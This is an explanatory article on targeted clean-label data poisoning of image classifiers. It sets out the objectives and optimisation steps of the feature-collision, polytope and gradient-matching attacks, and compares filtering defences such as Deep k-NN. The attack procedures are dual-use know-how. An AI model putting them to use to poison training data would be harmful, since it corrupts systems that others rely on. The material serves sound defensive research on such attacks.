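# Defences against clean-label data poisoning in transfer learning and full-network training

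## Clean-label poisoning and the ways a network meets poisoned data

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning system through its training data. In the clean-label form, the attacker slightly alters a few training images but leaves their labels correct, aiming to make the trained network misclassify one particular image. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) named this kind of attack in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Researchers have since proposed defences that remove suspicious images, change the training, clean the images or provably limit the damage. How well these defences work depends on what the attacker can do and which parts of the network the victim retrains.

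In one set-up from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019), the victim has a network trained on 48,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The victim wants to adapt the network using 500 more images, 50 from each class. The attacker has slightly changed the pixels in five of the 50 ship images. These five still look like ships and are labelled "ship". The attacker's target is one photograph of a frog that appears in neither training set. If the attack works, the adapted network classifies that frog as a ship but still classifies other frogs as frogs.

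The five altered ships are the poisons, and the frog photograph is the target image. The target's class is frog. The base class is ship, which is both the class the attacker takes the poisons from and the class the attacker wants the network to assign to the frog. The literature uses the term "target class" inconsistently. Zhu and colleagues use it for ship, while Shafahi and colleagues use it for the true class of the target image.

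### What the attacker controls

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can alter the pixels of the poisoned images within limits, but someone else assigns the labels and the victim trains the network. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) assumes the attacker does not know the network's initial weights or the random image order, crops and flips used in training.

The attacker also cannot alter the frog photograph. This separates poisoning from evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the test image to fool a trained network. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer that wants an organisation's spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, but it can send its own to people inside the organisation and wait for those messages to become training data.

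The usual account of image poisoning has the attacker post poisoned images online and wait for someone to collect them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe a more dependable method in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. The buyer cannot change the captions but can look for domains whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues estimated that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million images, would cost 60 dollars. As of 2023, they knew of no real case in which someone had poisoned a dataset of that size.

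The crudest way to get the frog called a ship would be to add its photograph to the training set with the label "ship", but anyone checking the labels would spot it. A clean-label poison passes that check because its label fits the picture. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested 48 professional labellers, each of whom inspected 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them corrupt. The labellers caught about 92% of the corrupt images when the attack had changed only labels. When it had changed only the pictures, they missed more than 86%, close to the 90% or so they would have missed by flagging images at random. This suggests that human reviewers can rarely detect a small change to a correctly labelled picture, although they may do better on images larger than CIFAR-10's tiny ones, and the picture-only group included some backdoor attacks.

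Testing the finished network does not help much more. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so if the frog were one of them, misclassifying it would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Older poisoning attacks were designed to degrade the network's overall performance, and a victim can detect those by testing on a private, trusted set, as Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues pointed out in *Bullseye Polytope* (2020). Geiping and colleagues describe a luggage scanner that passes its validation tests, goes into service and seems to work properly until it scans one particular suitcase.

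Backdoor attacks make a network misclassify any image that carries a trigger, such as a small patch. Some of these attacks also keep labels correct. Because the trigger must appear in the test image, the attacker needs control over both training data and test images, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks. A targeted clean-label attack needs no trigger because it targets an image chosen in advance, which reaches the network unaltered.

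### Features and the last layer

A neural network that classifies images passes each image through many layers, the last of which is simple. The layers up to and including the penultimate one form the feature extractor, which turns an image x into a vector of numbers, φ(x). These numbers are the image's features, and the space of all such vectors is the feature space. InceptionV3, a widely used image network, produces 2,048 features per image. Training tends to place images of the same class near each other in feature space, so distances there reflect what the images show more closely than pixel comparisons do.

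The last layer is linear. For each class it has a weight vector w and an offset b, and it computes the score w·φ(x) + b. The network predicts the class with the highest score. The boundary between any two classes, such as frog and ship, is the flat surface in feature space where their scores are equal.

The last layer receives only the image's features, φ(x). If an altered ship has features close to those of the frog photograph, the last layer can't easily separate them, however different the two pictures look to a person. Training pushes the altered ship onto the ship side of the boundary because it is labelled a ship. The frog photograph is not in the training set, so nothing pushes it back, and it may well end up on the ship side too. Attacks differ in how they arrange the poisons around the target, and some work on the network's weight updates instead of its features.

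### Which weights the poisons can change

In linear transfer learning, the victim freezes a feature extractor pretrained on clean data and trains only a new last layer. The poisons are in the new training set, which is often small, and they can change only the last layer's weights and biases. With 2,048 features and ten classes, that is 20,490 parameters. Each image's position in feature space stays fixed while the decision boundary moves, so an attacker who has a copy of the extractor can calculate beforehand exactly where each poison will lie.

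End-to-end fine-tuning also starts from a pre-trained network, but the victim updates all the layers on the new data. The poisons can therefore change the feature extractor as well as the last layer. This gives the attacker influence over far more weights, but training can also move the poisons away from where the attacker placed them in feature space. The network can learn to move the altered ships' features back among those of the other ships and leave the frog's where they were. Shafahi and colleagues found that the attack works differently in the two settings. When only the last layer trains, the decision boundary rotates until the target falls on the base class's side. When all layers train, the boundary hardly moves, and a successful attack shifts the target's features into the base class.

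Training from scratch begins with random weights, and the poisons are in the data from the first step, so they can change every weight in the network. The attacker has no finished feature space to aim at, because training will produce the one in which the frog and the ships lie. The attacker has to prepare the poisons on another network and hope that their effect carries over to the network the victim will train.

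Full-network training covers both end-to-end fine-tuning and training from scratch. The two are different problems for an attacker, and a result for one is weak evidence about the other. The terms used in the literature make them easy to confuse. Zhu and colleagues call fine-tuning a pre-trained network "end-to-end training", and Aghakhani and colleagues call it "end-to-end transfer learning".

Experiments described as transfer learning do not always move the network to a new dataset. When Shafahi and colleagues trained all layers, they fine-tuned the network on the same CIFAR-10 images it had already learned from, with the poisons added, so the poisons were present only in the last stretch of training. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) objected that this is not transfer learning in the usual sense. Their own benchmark trains the extractor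 on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, freezes it, and then trains a last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images.

### How much the attacker may change

The perturbation bound, written ε (epsilon), is the most that any pixel value of a poison may differ from the original, on a scale from 0 to 255. Under a bound of 8, a value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. Schwarzschild and colleagues fix the bound at 8 in their benchmark, and Geiping and colleagues allow up to 16. Zhu and colleagues set ε to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to 25.5 on the larger scale and so looser than either. Shafahi and colleagues mostly use a penalty that grows as the poison moves away from the original image, instead of a hard bound.

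The word "clean" may not fit poisons made with loose limits, because they can look wrong. Schwarzschild and colleagues show an aeroplane full of noise and an unrecognisable cat. Attacks at bounds of 25.5 and 8 are different threats, and a defence that works against one may not work against the other.

The poison budget is the share of the training set that the attacker may alter. Five ships among 500 images make a budget of 1%. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues also allows 1% on CIFAR-10, which means 25 poisons among 2,500 images in transfer learning and 500 among 50,000 when the network trains from scratch. They argue that the percentage alone is a poor basis for comparison, because the same percentage can have different effects in datasets of different sizes. It also understates how concentrated the poisons are. All of them come from one class, so in a balanced dataset of ten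 classes a budget of 1% means that a tenth of the base class is poison. (A trap for readers: Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, use the letter ε for the poison budget and not for the pixel bound.)

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the victim network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers, and its weights. A grey-box attacker knows only the architecture, and a black-box attacker knows neither. Grey-box and black-box attackers train substitute networks, make poisons that work on those, and rely on the poisons to transfer to the victim's network. In the frog example, the attacker has substitutes of several architectures. The attack is grey-box if the victim's architecture is among them and black-box if it is not.

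Definitions of white-box and grey-box attacks also vary. NIST includes the training data in what a white-box attacker knows, while *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, classes knowledge of part of the training data as grey-box. Xu and colleagues call their attacker white-box because it knows the clean data, the architecture and the training scheme. But each victim in their from-scratch experiments starts from fresh random weights, so the attack is grey-box under the stricter definition, which requires knowing the victim's weights. Strict white-box knowledge is most realistic for a frozen extractor, because its weights exist before the attack and are often public.

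In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence will be used and designs the poisons to get past it. Stopping an attack designed without that knowledge is a much easier test for a defence.

### Measuring attacks and defences

One trial consists of choosing a target image, making the poisons, training a network on the poisoned data and checking the network's label for the target. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the target receives the attacker's label. Any other wrong label counts as a failed attack. Shafahi and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both measure success this way. Xu and colleagues add that an average over randomly chosen targets combines images that are easy to poison with images that are hard to poison.

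Researchers tend to run few trials because each one requires training a network again. The standard error of a rate p observed over N independent trials is the square root of p(1 − p)/N. At a success rate of 50%, that is 5 percentage points for 100 trials and about 9 for 30, so small differences between two defences are often due to chance.

The defence success rate is the share of trials in which the attack fails. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, count only sets of poisons that worked without a defence, so the undefended rate is 0% by definition. The rate depends on which attacks are counted. Suppose 60 of 100 attacks work on an undefended network. With a defence, six of those 60 still work and the other 40 still fail. The attack success rate is then 6% of all 100 attacks. The defence success rate is 90% if one counts only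 the 60 attacks that had worked, and 94% if one counts all 100.

A victim could stop the attack by throwing away the whole training set, so a defence must also be judged by how much accuracy it loses on ordinary images and how much clean data it discards. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, require a defence to defeat the attack while keeping both losses low, and note that these requirements trade off against each other. They assume the defender does not know how many poisons there are, which image is the target, which class is the base class or which attack made the poisons. The defender therefore cannot just search one class, such as ships, for altered images, and has to set a threshold for flagging suspicious images across the entire dataset.

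The second drawback applies mainly to filters, the defences that delete suspected poisons before or during training. A defence that changes the training or cleans the images can keep every example, but it lowers accuracy instead. The damage a filter does depends on how much data it starts with. Deleting ten clean ship images from a training set with 5,000 would hardly matter, but the victim in the frog example has only 45.

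## How the attacks place their poisons

A defence should look for different things depending on how the attacker made the poisons. Most evaluations of defences use one or more of four attacks: feature collision, convex polytope, bullseye polytope and gradient matching. As recently as 2026, Han and colleagues tested their defence on all of them except convex polytope, from which bullseye polytope developed.

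In each attack, the attacker has a copy of the target image and some ordinary images of the base class. A program adjusts the pixels of the base images step by step to minimise a quantity called the objective. The attacks differ mainly in that objective. In the formulas below, t is the target image (the frog photograph), s is an original ship photograph and p is the poison that the attacker makes from s.

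### Feature collision

Feature collision moves the altered ship onto the frog in feature space. Shafahi and colleagues search for the image p that minimises

‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖² + β‖p − s‖²

The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the target in feature space. The second is the squared distance between the poison and the original ship in pixels, which keeps the poison looking like a ship. β sets the balance between the two terms. A large β leaves the ship nearly untouched, but its features may still be far from the frog's. Reducing β brings the features closer and makes the changes to the image more visible.

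The search starts at p = s and repeats two steps. The first changes the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the feature distance fastest. The second replaces the result, p̂, with (p̂ + λβs)/(1 + λβ), where λ is the step size. This weighted average of the new image and the original ship pulls the pixels partway back to the original. On InceptionV3, Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds or once the poison came within 3 units of the target, a threshold they took from the smallest distance between any two training images. A version in their supplement replaces the second term with a hard perturbation bound and clips every pixel to that bound after each step. The attack still worked every time on InceptionV3 with a bound of 2 out of 255.

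Zhu and colleagues give a condition under which a collision succeeds. If the last layer fits the poison, the poison lies on the ship side of the decision boundary, and its distance from the boundary is its margin. Any point closer to the poison than this margin must also be on the ship side, so if the frog is that close, the network will classify it as a ship.

The last layer therefore has to fit the poison, which is easy when it has more weights than there are training images. In the main experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, a last layer with 2,048 weights learned to separate dogs from fish using 1,801 images, one of them a poison. It could fit every image, and its decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average to include the poison. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials. Han and colleagues trained a network on 50,000 images, but its last layer had only about 5,000 parameters (512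 features for each of ten classes). Feature collision succeeded in only 15–35% of their trials, with 20 trials per setting, although the attacker had the victim's extractor and 500 poisons. Having fewer parameters than training images may be part of the reason.

The attacker needs the victim's extractor, including its weights, but doesn't need the victim's training data.

When the victim trains every layer, the poison can drift back towards ordinary ships, so Shafahi and colleagues add a watermark, a faint overlay of the target on the base image. Before the search begins, they replace s with

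γt + (1 − γ)s

where γ is the opacity, usually 0.2 or 0.3. The poison then contains part of the frog's actual picture, which makes it harder for retrained layers to separate the two.

Watermarking can change an image far more than later benchmarks allow. At an opacity of 0.3, a pixel with value 100 in the ship photograph and 200 in the frog photograph becomes 130. The largest possible change is about 76, while the benchmarks set limits of 8 or 16. To guarantee staying within a limit of 8, an attacker would have to keep the opacity to about 3%. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 30% watermark is hard to notice for some targets.

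The watermark also has to be used on several poisons, because the network can learn a feature that separates a single poison from the target. Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisons made from 50 different base images, and their fairly small network did not learn features that separated all of them from the target. The attack no longer worked reliably when they left out the feature-space search, the variety of base images or the watermark.

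### Convex polytope

An attacker who lacks the victim's extractor can train several substitute networks and try to make the poisons collide with the target in all of them. Zhu and colleagues tried this and found two problems. First, a collision has to match every number in the target's feature vector, which places hundreds or thousands of constraints on each poison for each substitute. Poisons optimised to meet these constraints often showed visible traces of the target. When the target was a fish and the base images were hooks, a fish's tail appeared in one of the poisons. Second, a collision in the substitutes may not carry over to the victim's network, because its feature space is different.

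The convex polytope attack uses a looser condition. Several poisons surround the target, and none of them has to be close to it.

A small example shows why this works when the last layer is linear. Let w·φ(x) + b be the ship score minus the frog score, so that a positive value means "ship". Suppose the feature space has two dimensions, the poisons are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the frog photograph is at (0, 0). Training ends with weights w = (0.2, 0.1) and bias b = 0.5. The poisons score

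- 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7
- 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6
- −0.2 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.2

All three scores are positive, so the last layer has fitted the poisons' labels. The frog scores 0.5, the mean of the three, and the network classifies it as a ship.

The result does not depend on these particular weights. The frog's position is the average of the poisons' positions, and a linear layer turns an average of positions into the same average of scores. For any coefficients c₁, c₂, … that add up to 1,

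w·(Σⱼ cⱼφ(pⱼ)) + b = Σⱼ cⱼ(w·φ(pⱼ) + b)

If every poison scores above zero and no coefficient is negative, the right-hand side is above zero, so the left-hand side is too. All such averages together form the convex hull of the poisons, a shape with poisons at its corners (a triangle in the example). With ten classes, the argument applies to the ship score minus each of the other nine scores in turn.

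Zhu and colleagues also proved that if the target lies outside the hull, some linear classifier fits every poison and still classifies the target correctly. For example, if the frog is moved to (1, 1), outside the triangle, the classifier with w = (−1, −1) and b = 1.5 gives the poisons scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 3.5. It gives the frog a score of −0.5, so the frog is still classified as a frog. The attack is therefore guaranteed to work against every last layer that fits the poisons if and only if the target is inside the hull.

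To put the target inside, the attacker minimises

½ Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼφᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²

Here φᵢ is the extractor of substitute network i, and pⱼ is poison j. The inner sum is a weighted average of the poisons' features, so the numerator is the squared distance from the target's features to that average. Dividing by the squared length of the target's feature vector stops a network with large feature values from dominating the total. For each network, the coefficients cᵢⱼ must be at least zero and add up to 1, but they may differ between networks, so the target can be in a different part of the hull in each one. Each poison must stay within the perturbation bound ε.

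The search alternates between the coefficients and the poisons. It first holds the poisons fixed and finds the coefficients that bring the average closest to the target in each network. It then holds the coefficients fixed, changes the poisons' pixels by one step and clips them to the bound. Zhu and colleagues ran up to 4,000 rounds with as many as 18 substitutes, made by training three versions of each of six architectures. They also used dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, so that one substitute behaves like many slightly different networks.

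In practice, the guarantee rarely applies in full. Five poisons span at most four dimensions of a feature space with hundreds, so the target is unlikely to lie exactly inside their hull in a network the attacker has never seen. Zhu and colleagues argue that being near the hull can be enough. If the attack tolerates a gap of ρ, a collision needs the target to be within ρ of a poison, while the polytope attack needs it to be within ρ of some point in the hull, which allows the target to lie in a much larger region.

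The attacker doesn't need the victim's architecture or weights, but does need images similar to those used to train the victim's feature extractor. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained substitute models without any of the victim's pre-training images, convex polytope and their own bullseye polytope both succeeded only 20–25% of the time in linear transfer learning.

### Bullseye polytope

The convex polytope objective falls to zero as soon as the target is inside the hull, so further optimisation does not move the target deeper inside. Aghakhani and colleagues noticed that the target therefore tends to stay near the edge, where a slight difference between the substitute's feature space and the victim's can put it outside. In the triangle example, a frog at (0.4, 0.4) gives an objective of zero, but adding 0.2 to each coordinate puts it outside the triangle, while a frog at (0, 0) stays inside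 after the same shift.

Bullseye polytope fixes every coefficient at 1/k, where k is the number of poisons, and minimises

½ Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²

The average is now the poisons' centre of mass, so the objective is zero only when the target is at that point. In the earlier worked example, the frog is at the centre, (0, 0), so the objective is zero.

To test whether centring itself helps, rather than just fixing the coefficients, Aghakhani and colleagues also tried nine sets of unequal fixed coefficients. The more even sets generally did better, especially against architectures missing from the substitutes. Convex polytope's search produced rather uneven coefficients, with some poisons contributing little. These results are good evidence that the central position itself helps the poisons transfer.

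Bullseye polytope's simpler objective also makes it faster. Making five poisons with 4,000 rounds of convex polytope took 1,002 minutes on average, compared with 47 minutes for bullseye polytope, because most of convex polytope's time was spent finding coefficients. The shorter run time lets attackers make more poisons and researchers run more trials.

Bullseye polytope may look like feature collision with several poisons, and Zhu and colleagues did describe their multi-poison collision attack as convex polytope with equal coefficients. Aghakhani and colleagues corrected this. The collision attack adds up a separate distance for each poison, whereas bullseye polytope measures one distance, from the target to the average. Some algebra makes the difference clear. Write m for the average of the poisons' features in one network. Then

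Σⱼ ‖φ(pⱼ) − φ(t)‖² = k‖m − φ(t)‖² + Σⱼ ‖φ(pⱼ) − m‖²

Collision minimises the whole sum, while bullseye polytope minimises only the first part and leaves the poisons free to spread out. In the triangle example, the first part is 0 and the second is 4, so collision would keep pulling the poisons inwards even though they are already centred on the frog.

In bullseye polytope, the attacker knows at least as much about the victim as in convex polytope. When Han and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's extractor, bullseye polytope succeeded in 95–100% of trials, compared with 15–35% for feature collision. The last layer in those tests had far fewer parameters than there were training images, so surrounding the target can work well even when the layer is not guaranteed to fit every poison. Without the victim's extractor, the fit is often imperfect. In one test by Aghakhani and colleagues with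 five poisons, the victims' networks assigned only 84% of the poisons to their labelled class. Failures usually occurred because the victim's clean data included images of the target's class very close to the target.

The attacker can also target an object instead of a single photograph by replacing φᵢ(t) with the average features of several photographs of the object. In linear transfer learning, with cars photographed from all sides, using five photographs instead of one raised the success rate on unseen angles by more than 16 points, to about 50%.

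### Gradient matching

Feature collision and the two polytope attacks place poisons at chosen positions in feature space. Gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in *Witches' Brew*, targets the updates to the network's weights.

During training, a loss function L measures how badly the network's outputs fit the labels. Its gradient has one number per weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Each training step moves the weights a little in the direction opposite to the gradient.

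Ideally, the attacker would choose the pixel changes Δ that minimise

L(t, "ship"; θ(Δ))

This is the loss for the frog photograph with the label "ship", and it is low when the network classifies the frog as a ship. The victim obtains the weights θ(Δ) by minimising the ordinary training loss on the poisoned data. One minimisation is nested inside another, so solving the problem directly would mean tracing the effect of every pixel change through all of training, which is impractical for a deep network. MetaPoison, an earlier attack, traces the effect through a few training steps at a time and still needs a lot of computation.

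Geiping and colleagues start from the crude attack of adding the frog to the training set with the label "ship". That mislabelled frog would contribute a gradient, g_t, at each training step. The attacker can't add it, but can alter correctly labelled ships until their combined gradient, g_p, has a similar effect. The sizes of gradients change greatly during training, so the attack matches only their direction. It minimises

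1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The objective is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. Any angle of less than 90 degrees is enough to lower the frog's loss for the label "ship", because a small step of size α against g_p changes that loss by about −α(g_t · g_p).

When Geiping and colleagues matched the sizes of the gradients as well as their directions, the attack's success rate in from-scratch training on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 61%. Matching both worked better only on very narrow networks.

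To make the poisons, the attacker trains a network on clean data, or downloads one, and freezes its weights. The program then does the following:

1. It picks images from the base class and gives each a random small perturbation.
2. It computes g_t and g_p on the frozen network and adjusts the poisons' pixels to reduce the angle between them.
3. It clips the pixels to the perturbation bound and repeats, 250 times in all.
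4. It starts again from new random perturbations, eight times in total, and keeps the set with the best alignment.

At each step the program also shifts, crops and sometimes flips the poisons at random, because victims usually do the same to their training images. Against victims who altered their images, this raised the attack's success rate from 32.5% to 91% (standard errors of about 12 and 6 points). Against victims who did not, the attack succeeded every time even without the random changes. Each figure comes from ten targets and eight trained networks per target, at a bound of 16.

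Geiping and colleagues partly explain why poisons that match the gradient on one frozen network should affect another network that starts from random weights. They prove that if the training gradient stays aligned with g_t and the steps are small enough, each step lowers the frog's loss for the label "ship". If the alignment lasts, g_t eventually shrinks to zero. This doesn't guarantee misclassification, since a gradient can vanish where the loss is still high. The proof also assumes the alignment, which the attacker has arranged for only one set of weights.

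Measurements by Geiping and colleagues support the assumption. They tracked the cosine between g_t and the gradient of each training batch, clean images included. With poisons in the data, the average cosine stayed positive throughout training. On clean data, it started positive and then became negative, so ordinary training was pushing the frog away from the label "ship".

The mismatch between the attacker's network and the victim's remains a weakness. *Sleeper Agent* (2021), which uses gradient matching to plant backdoors, notes that poisons can overfit to a network trained on clean data, while the victim's network trains on poisoned data. Xu and colleagues also found that success varied widely among 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10. Still, *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) calls gradient alignment the "current gold standard" for clean-label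 poisoning.

In the standard form of the attack, the attacker needs to know the victim's architecture and have a trained network and the images to be poisoned, but doesn't need the victim's weights or the rest of the training set. In one ImageNet test, Geiping and colleagues trained the attacker's network on a random half of the data, and the victim then trained on another random half of the combined clean and poisoned images. The attack still succeeded 80% of the time, though over only five runs.

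### Fixed features and changing weights

The two approaches are closely related when only the last layer trains. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, observe that the gradient of a linear layer is proportional to the features it receives. With the usual loss for classification, an image's gradient for the weights of class c is

(q_c − y_c) φ(x)

where q_c is the probability that the network gives to class c, and y_c is 1 if c is the image's label and 0 otherwise. The poison and the mislabelled frog both have the label "ship". If their features are identical, their probabilities are too, and so are their gradients. A perfect feature collision is therefore also a perfect gradient match for the last layer. The same is roughly true of a bullseye on average, provided that the network gives the poisons and the target similar probabilities.

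The link weakens when the other layers train as well. Two images with the same final features can have quite different gradients in the earlier layers, because those gradients also depend on how the network computed the features. Updating the earlier layers also changes φ, so the poisons may not stay where the attacker placed them.

Zhu and colleagues partly adapted the polytope approach to end-to-end fine-tuning. They divide each substitute network into blocks, apply the objective to each block's output features and add up the results, so that the poisons surround the target at several depths. Aghakhani and colleagues do the same with bullseye polytope. Both groups fine-tuned the victim's network with a small learning rate of 0.0001, which limits how far the features can move. Geiping and colleagues report that feature-space attacks are much less successful when the network is trained from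 scratch.

Gradient matching includes the weights of every layer in its objective, and its poisons are meant to push those weights in the direction the attacker wants throughout training. This makes the matching problem harder. Yang and colleagues took sets of 500 poisons and looked for the smallest subset that made the attack succeed. That subset contained about 90% of the poisons in transfer learning with bullseye polytope, but only 8% in training from scratch with gradient matching. They explain that a gradient across the whole network has far more dimensions than one across the last layer, so small pixel changes can bring the gradients of only a few images close to the one the attacker wants.

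The attacks also differ in what a defender can detect. A poison that collides with the frog in feature space, or helps to surround it, is a ship image whose neighbours are frogs, and a filter can look for that. Gradient matching doesn't require the poison to be near the frog. In a victim's network trained on CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues found that the poisons were spread out much like clean images of the base class.

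## Filtering by position in feature space

Peri and colleagues designed a filter, Deep k-NN, to catch altered ship images that are surrounded by frog images in feature space. It is named after k-nearest neighbours, an old method that gives an item the most common label among the k items closest to it. The filter removes any image whose existing label differs from the one this method would give it. "Deep" means that the distances are between features from a deep network, not between pixels.

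### The Deep k-NN algorithm

The victim needs a trained feature extractor before the filtering begins. The filter then does the following:

1. It passes every training image through the extractor and stores the features.
2. For each image, it finds the k images with the closest features, measured in a straight line (Euclidean distance).
3. It counts the labels of those k neighbours.
4. It keeps the image if the image's own label is the commonest or ties for commonest. Otherwise it removes the image.

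The victim trains on the remaining images. The filter keeps an image if its label is the most common among its neighbours, even without a majority, so a ship whose neighbours are four ships, three frogs and two birds stays. Every count uses the complete training set, so a poison still counts as a ship neighbour for the other poisons even if the filter removes it.

The victim doesn't need to know the target, the base class or the attack, and only has to choose k, the number of surrounding images the filter checks. The filter relies on the labels of those images, but a clean-label attacker can't change them.

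### Three simpler filters

Peri and colleagues compared Deep k-NN with three other ways of removing images.

The L2-norm outlier filter, or class-centre filter, averages the features of a class's images to find its centre. It then removes a fixed share of each class, starting with the images farthest from the centre. A ship image altered to lie near the frogs in feature space should be far from the centre of the ship class.

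However, the centre is an average that includes the poisons, so they shift it towards themselves. Let D be the distance between the average clean ship and the average poison, and let α be the share of the ship class that is poison. The centre is then αD from the average clean ship and (1 − α)D from the average poison. With five poisons among 50 ships, the distances are 0.1D and 0.9D, and the poisons stand out. With 25 poisons among 50 ships, both distances are 0.5D, and distance from the centre does little to distinguish the poisons from the clean ships.

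A one-class SVM (support vector machine) draws a boundary around most of a class's images in feature space and flags the images outside it. Peri and colleagues fitted one to each class, setting the parameter ν to 0.01, which should leave roughly 1% of the class outside the boundary.

Random removal deletes images regardless of their content. It serves as a control, because an attack may fail simply from losing a few of its poisons.

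### How many neighbours to count

Suppose five poisons surround the frog photograph and all their other neighbours are frogs. Each poison has the other four poisons as ship neighbours. With k = 8, its neighbours may be four ships and four frogs, and the tie keeps it in the training set. With k = 9, they are four ships and five frogs, so the filter removes it. With n poisons, each has n − 1 ship neighbours, so k must be at least 2n − 1 for the filter to remove them.

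Peri and colleagues' rule is slightly stricter. They say k should exceed 2n, which means at least 11 for five poisons. The rules may differ because theirs counts an image as its own neighbour. Their formal definition doesn't exclude this, and an image is at distance zero from itself. Each poison would then have five ship votes, so k = 10 could tie and k = 11 would be the first safe value. But when Aghakhani and colleagues later ran the filter with k = 1, it removed about 36 of 500 images, which would be impossible if each image's nearest neighbour were itself.

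Neither rule guarantees that a poison is removed, because some of its other neighbours may not be frogs. With k = 9, a poison whose neighbours are four ships, three frogs and two birds stays in the training set. A clean ship among the neighbours would also make removal less likely. Peri and colleagues found that this rarely mattered in practice, since the features of each class formed a fairly tight cluster and a poison's neighbours usually came from only two classes.

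A bigger difficulty is that the victim doesn't know n. Peri and colleagues therefore recommend setting k to between one and two times the number of images in the largest class, which the victim does know. With 50 images per class, k would be between 50 and 100. By the calculation above, k = 50 is enough for up to 25 poisons, half of the ship class.

The upper limit on k protects clean images. A clean frog has 49 other frogs in the training set. If ships are the next closest class, its 99 nearest neighbours are 49 frogs and 50 ships, and the filter removes it. Peri and colleagues saw roughly this pattern when they varied k. Accuracy on ordinary test images was highest with k between 10 and 100, fell slightly above 100 and fell sharply above 200. Attacks failed on all eight of their network architectures once k passed 50. Their score combining poisons found with clean images wrongly removed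 peaked when k was between one and two times the class size. These tests all used convex polytope attacks with five poisons, so they show that a large k does little harm but not how well the advice works against many poisons. The advice also assumes that frogs outnumber the poisons, which may not be true when classes differ in size.

### The original experiments

For their first experiment, Peri and colleagues made 16 sets of 50 watermarked feature collision poisons, following the end-to-end fine-tuning set-up of Shafahi and colleagues. The network was a modified AlexNet, a small and fairly old design. They trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images, filtered the mixture of clean images and poisons, and fine-tuned the network on the rest for ten epochs.

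The second experiment used the convex polytope attack in the set-up from the frog example, with 500 images for adapting the network. Peri and colleagues made 102 sets of five poisons and tested them on eight architectures. The attack was grey-box for six of these and black-box for the other two. The experiment apparently used linear transfer learning, since its learning rate of 0.1 is the one Aghakhani and colleagues use when they train only the last layer.

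| Attack | Filter | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Defence success rate | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN (k = 5,000) | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% | 74.6% |
| Feature collision | Class-centre distance | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Feature collision | One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 37.5% | 74.5% |
| Feature collision | Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 74.5% |
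| Convex polytope | Deep k-NN (k = 50) | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Convex polytope | Class-centre distance | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99.0% | 93.4% |
| Convex polytope | One-class SVM | 114 of 510 | 7.1% | 29.9% | 91.7% |
| Convex polytope | Random removal | 47 of 510 | 10.0% | 33.2% | 91.3% |

(For feature collision, the text of the paper gives the share removed at random as 1%, but 84 of 800 poisons fits the table's 10%. Peri and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which removes no images, against the convex polytope attack.)

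The defence success rates count only sets of poisons that worked on an undefended network, so every failed attack in the table is due to the filter or to chance in retraining. There were 16 sets of feature collision poisons, so each set accounts for 6.25 percentage points, and the class-centre filter's 50% success rate means that it stopped eight attacks.

Deep k-NN found almost every poison, but most of the images it removed were clean. In the convex polytope experiment, it removed 4.3% of the clean images, or about 21, compared with five poisons. In the feature collision experiment, it removed 0.6%, or about 300, compared with 50 poisons. Accuracy still fell only slightly, from an average of about 94% across the eight architectures with ordinary training to 93.9% after filtering.

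The class-centre filter removed about as many images from each class as there were poisons, an advantage that a real victim would lack without knowing the number of poisons. In the feature collision experiment, it removed 1% of each class, about 50 images, and there were 50 poisons. In the convex polytope experiment, there were five poisons, and the loss of 9.1% of clean images implies that the filter removed five images per class. In both cases it could have caught every poison, but only if it removed no clean images from the base class. It caught nearly all of the convex polytope poisons but only half of the feature collision poisons. Part of the reason may be that 5,000 ships include many more naturally unusual images than 50 do.

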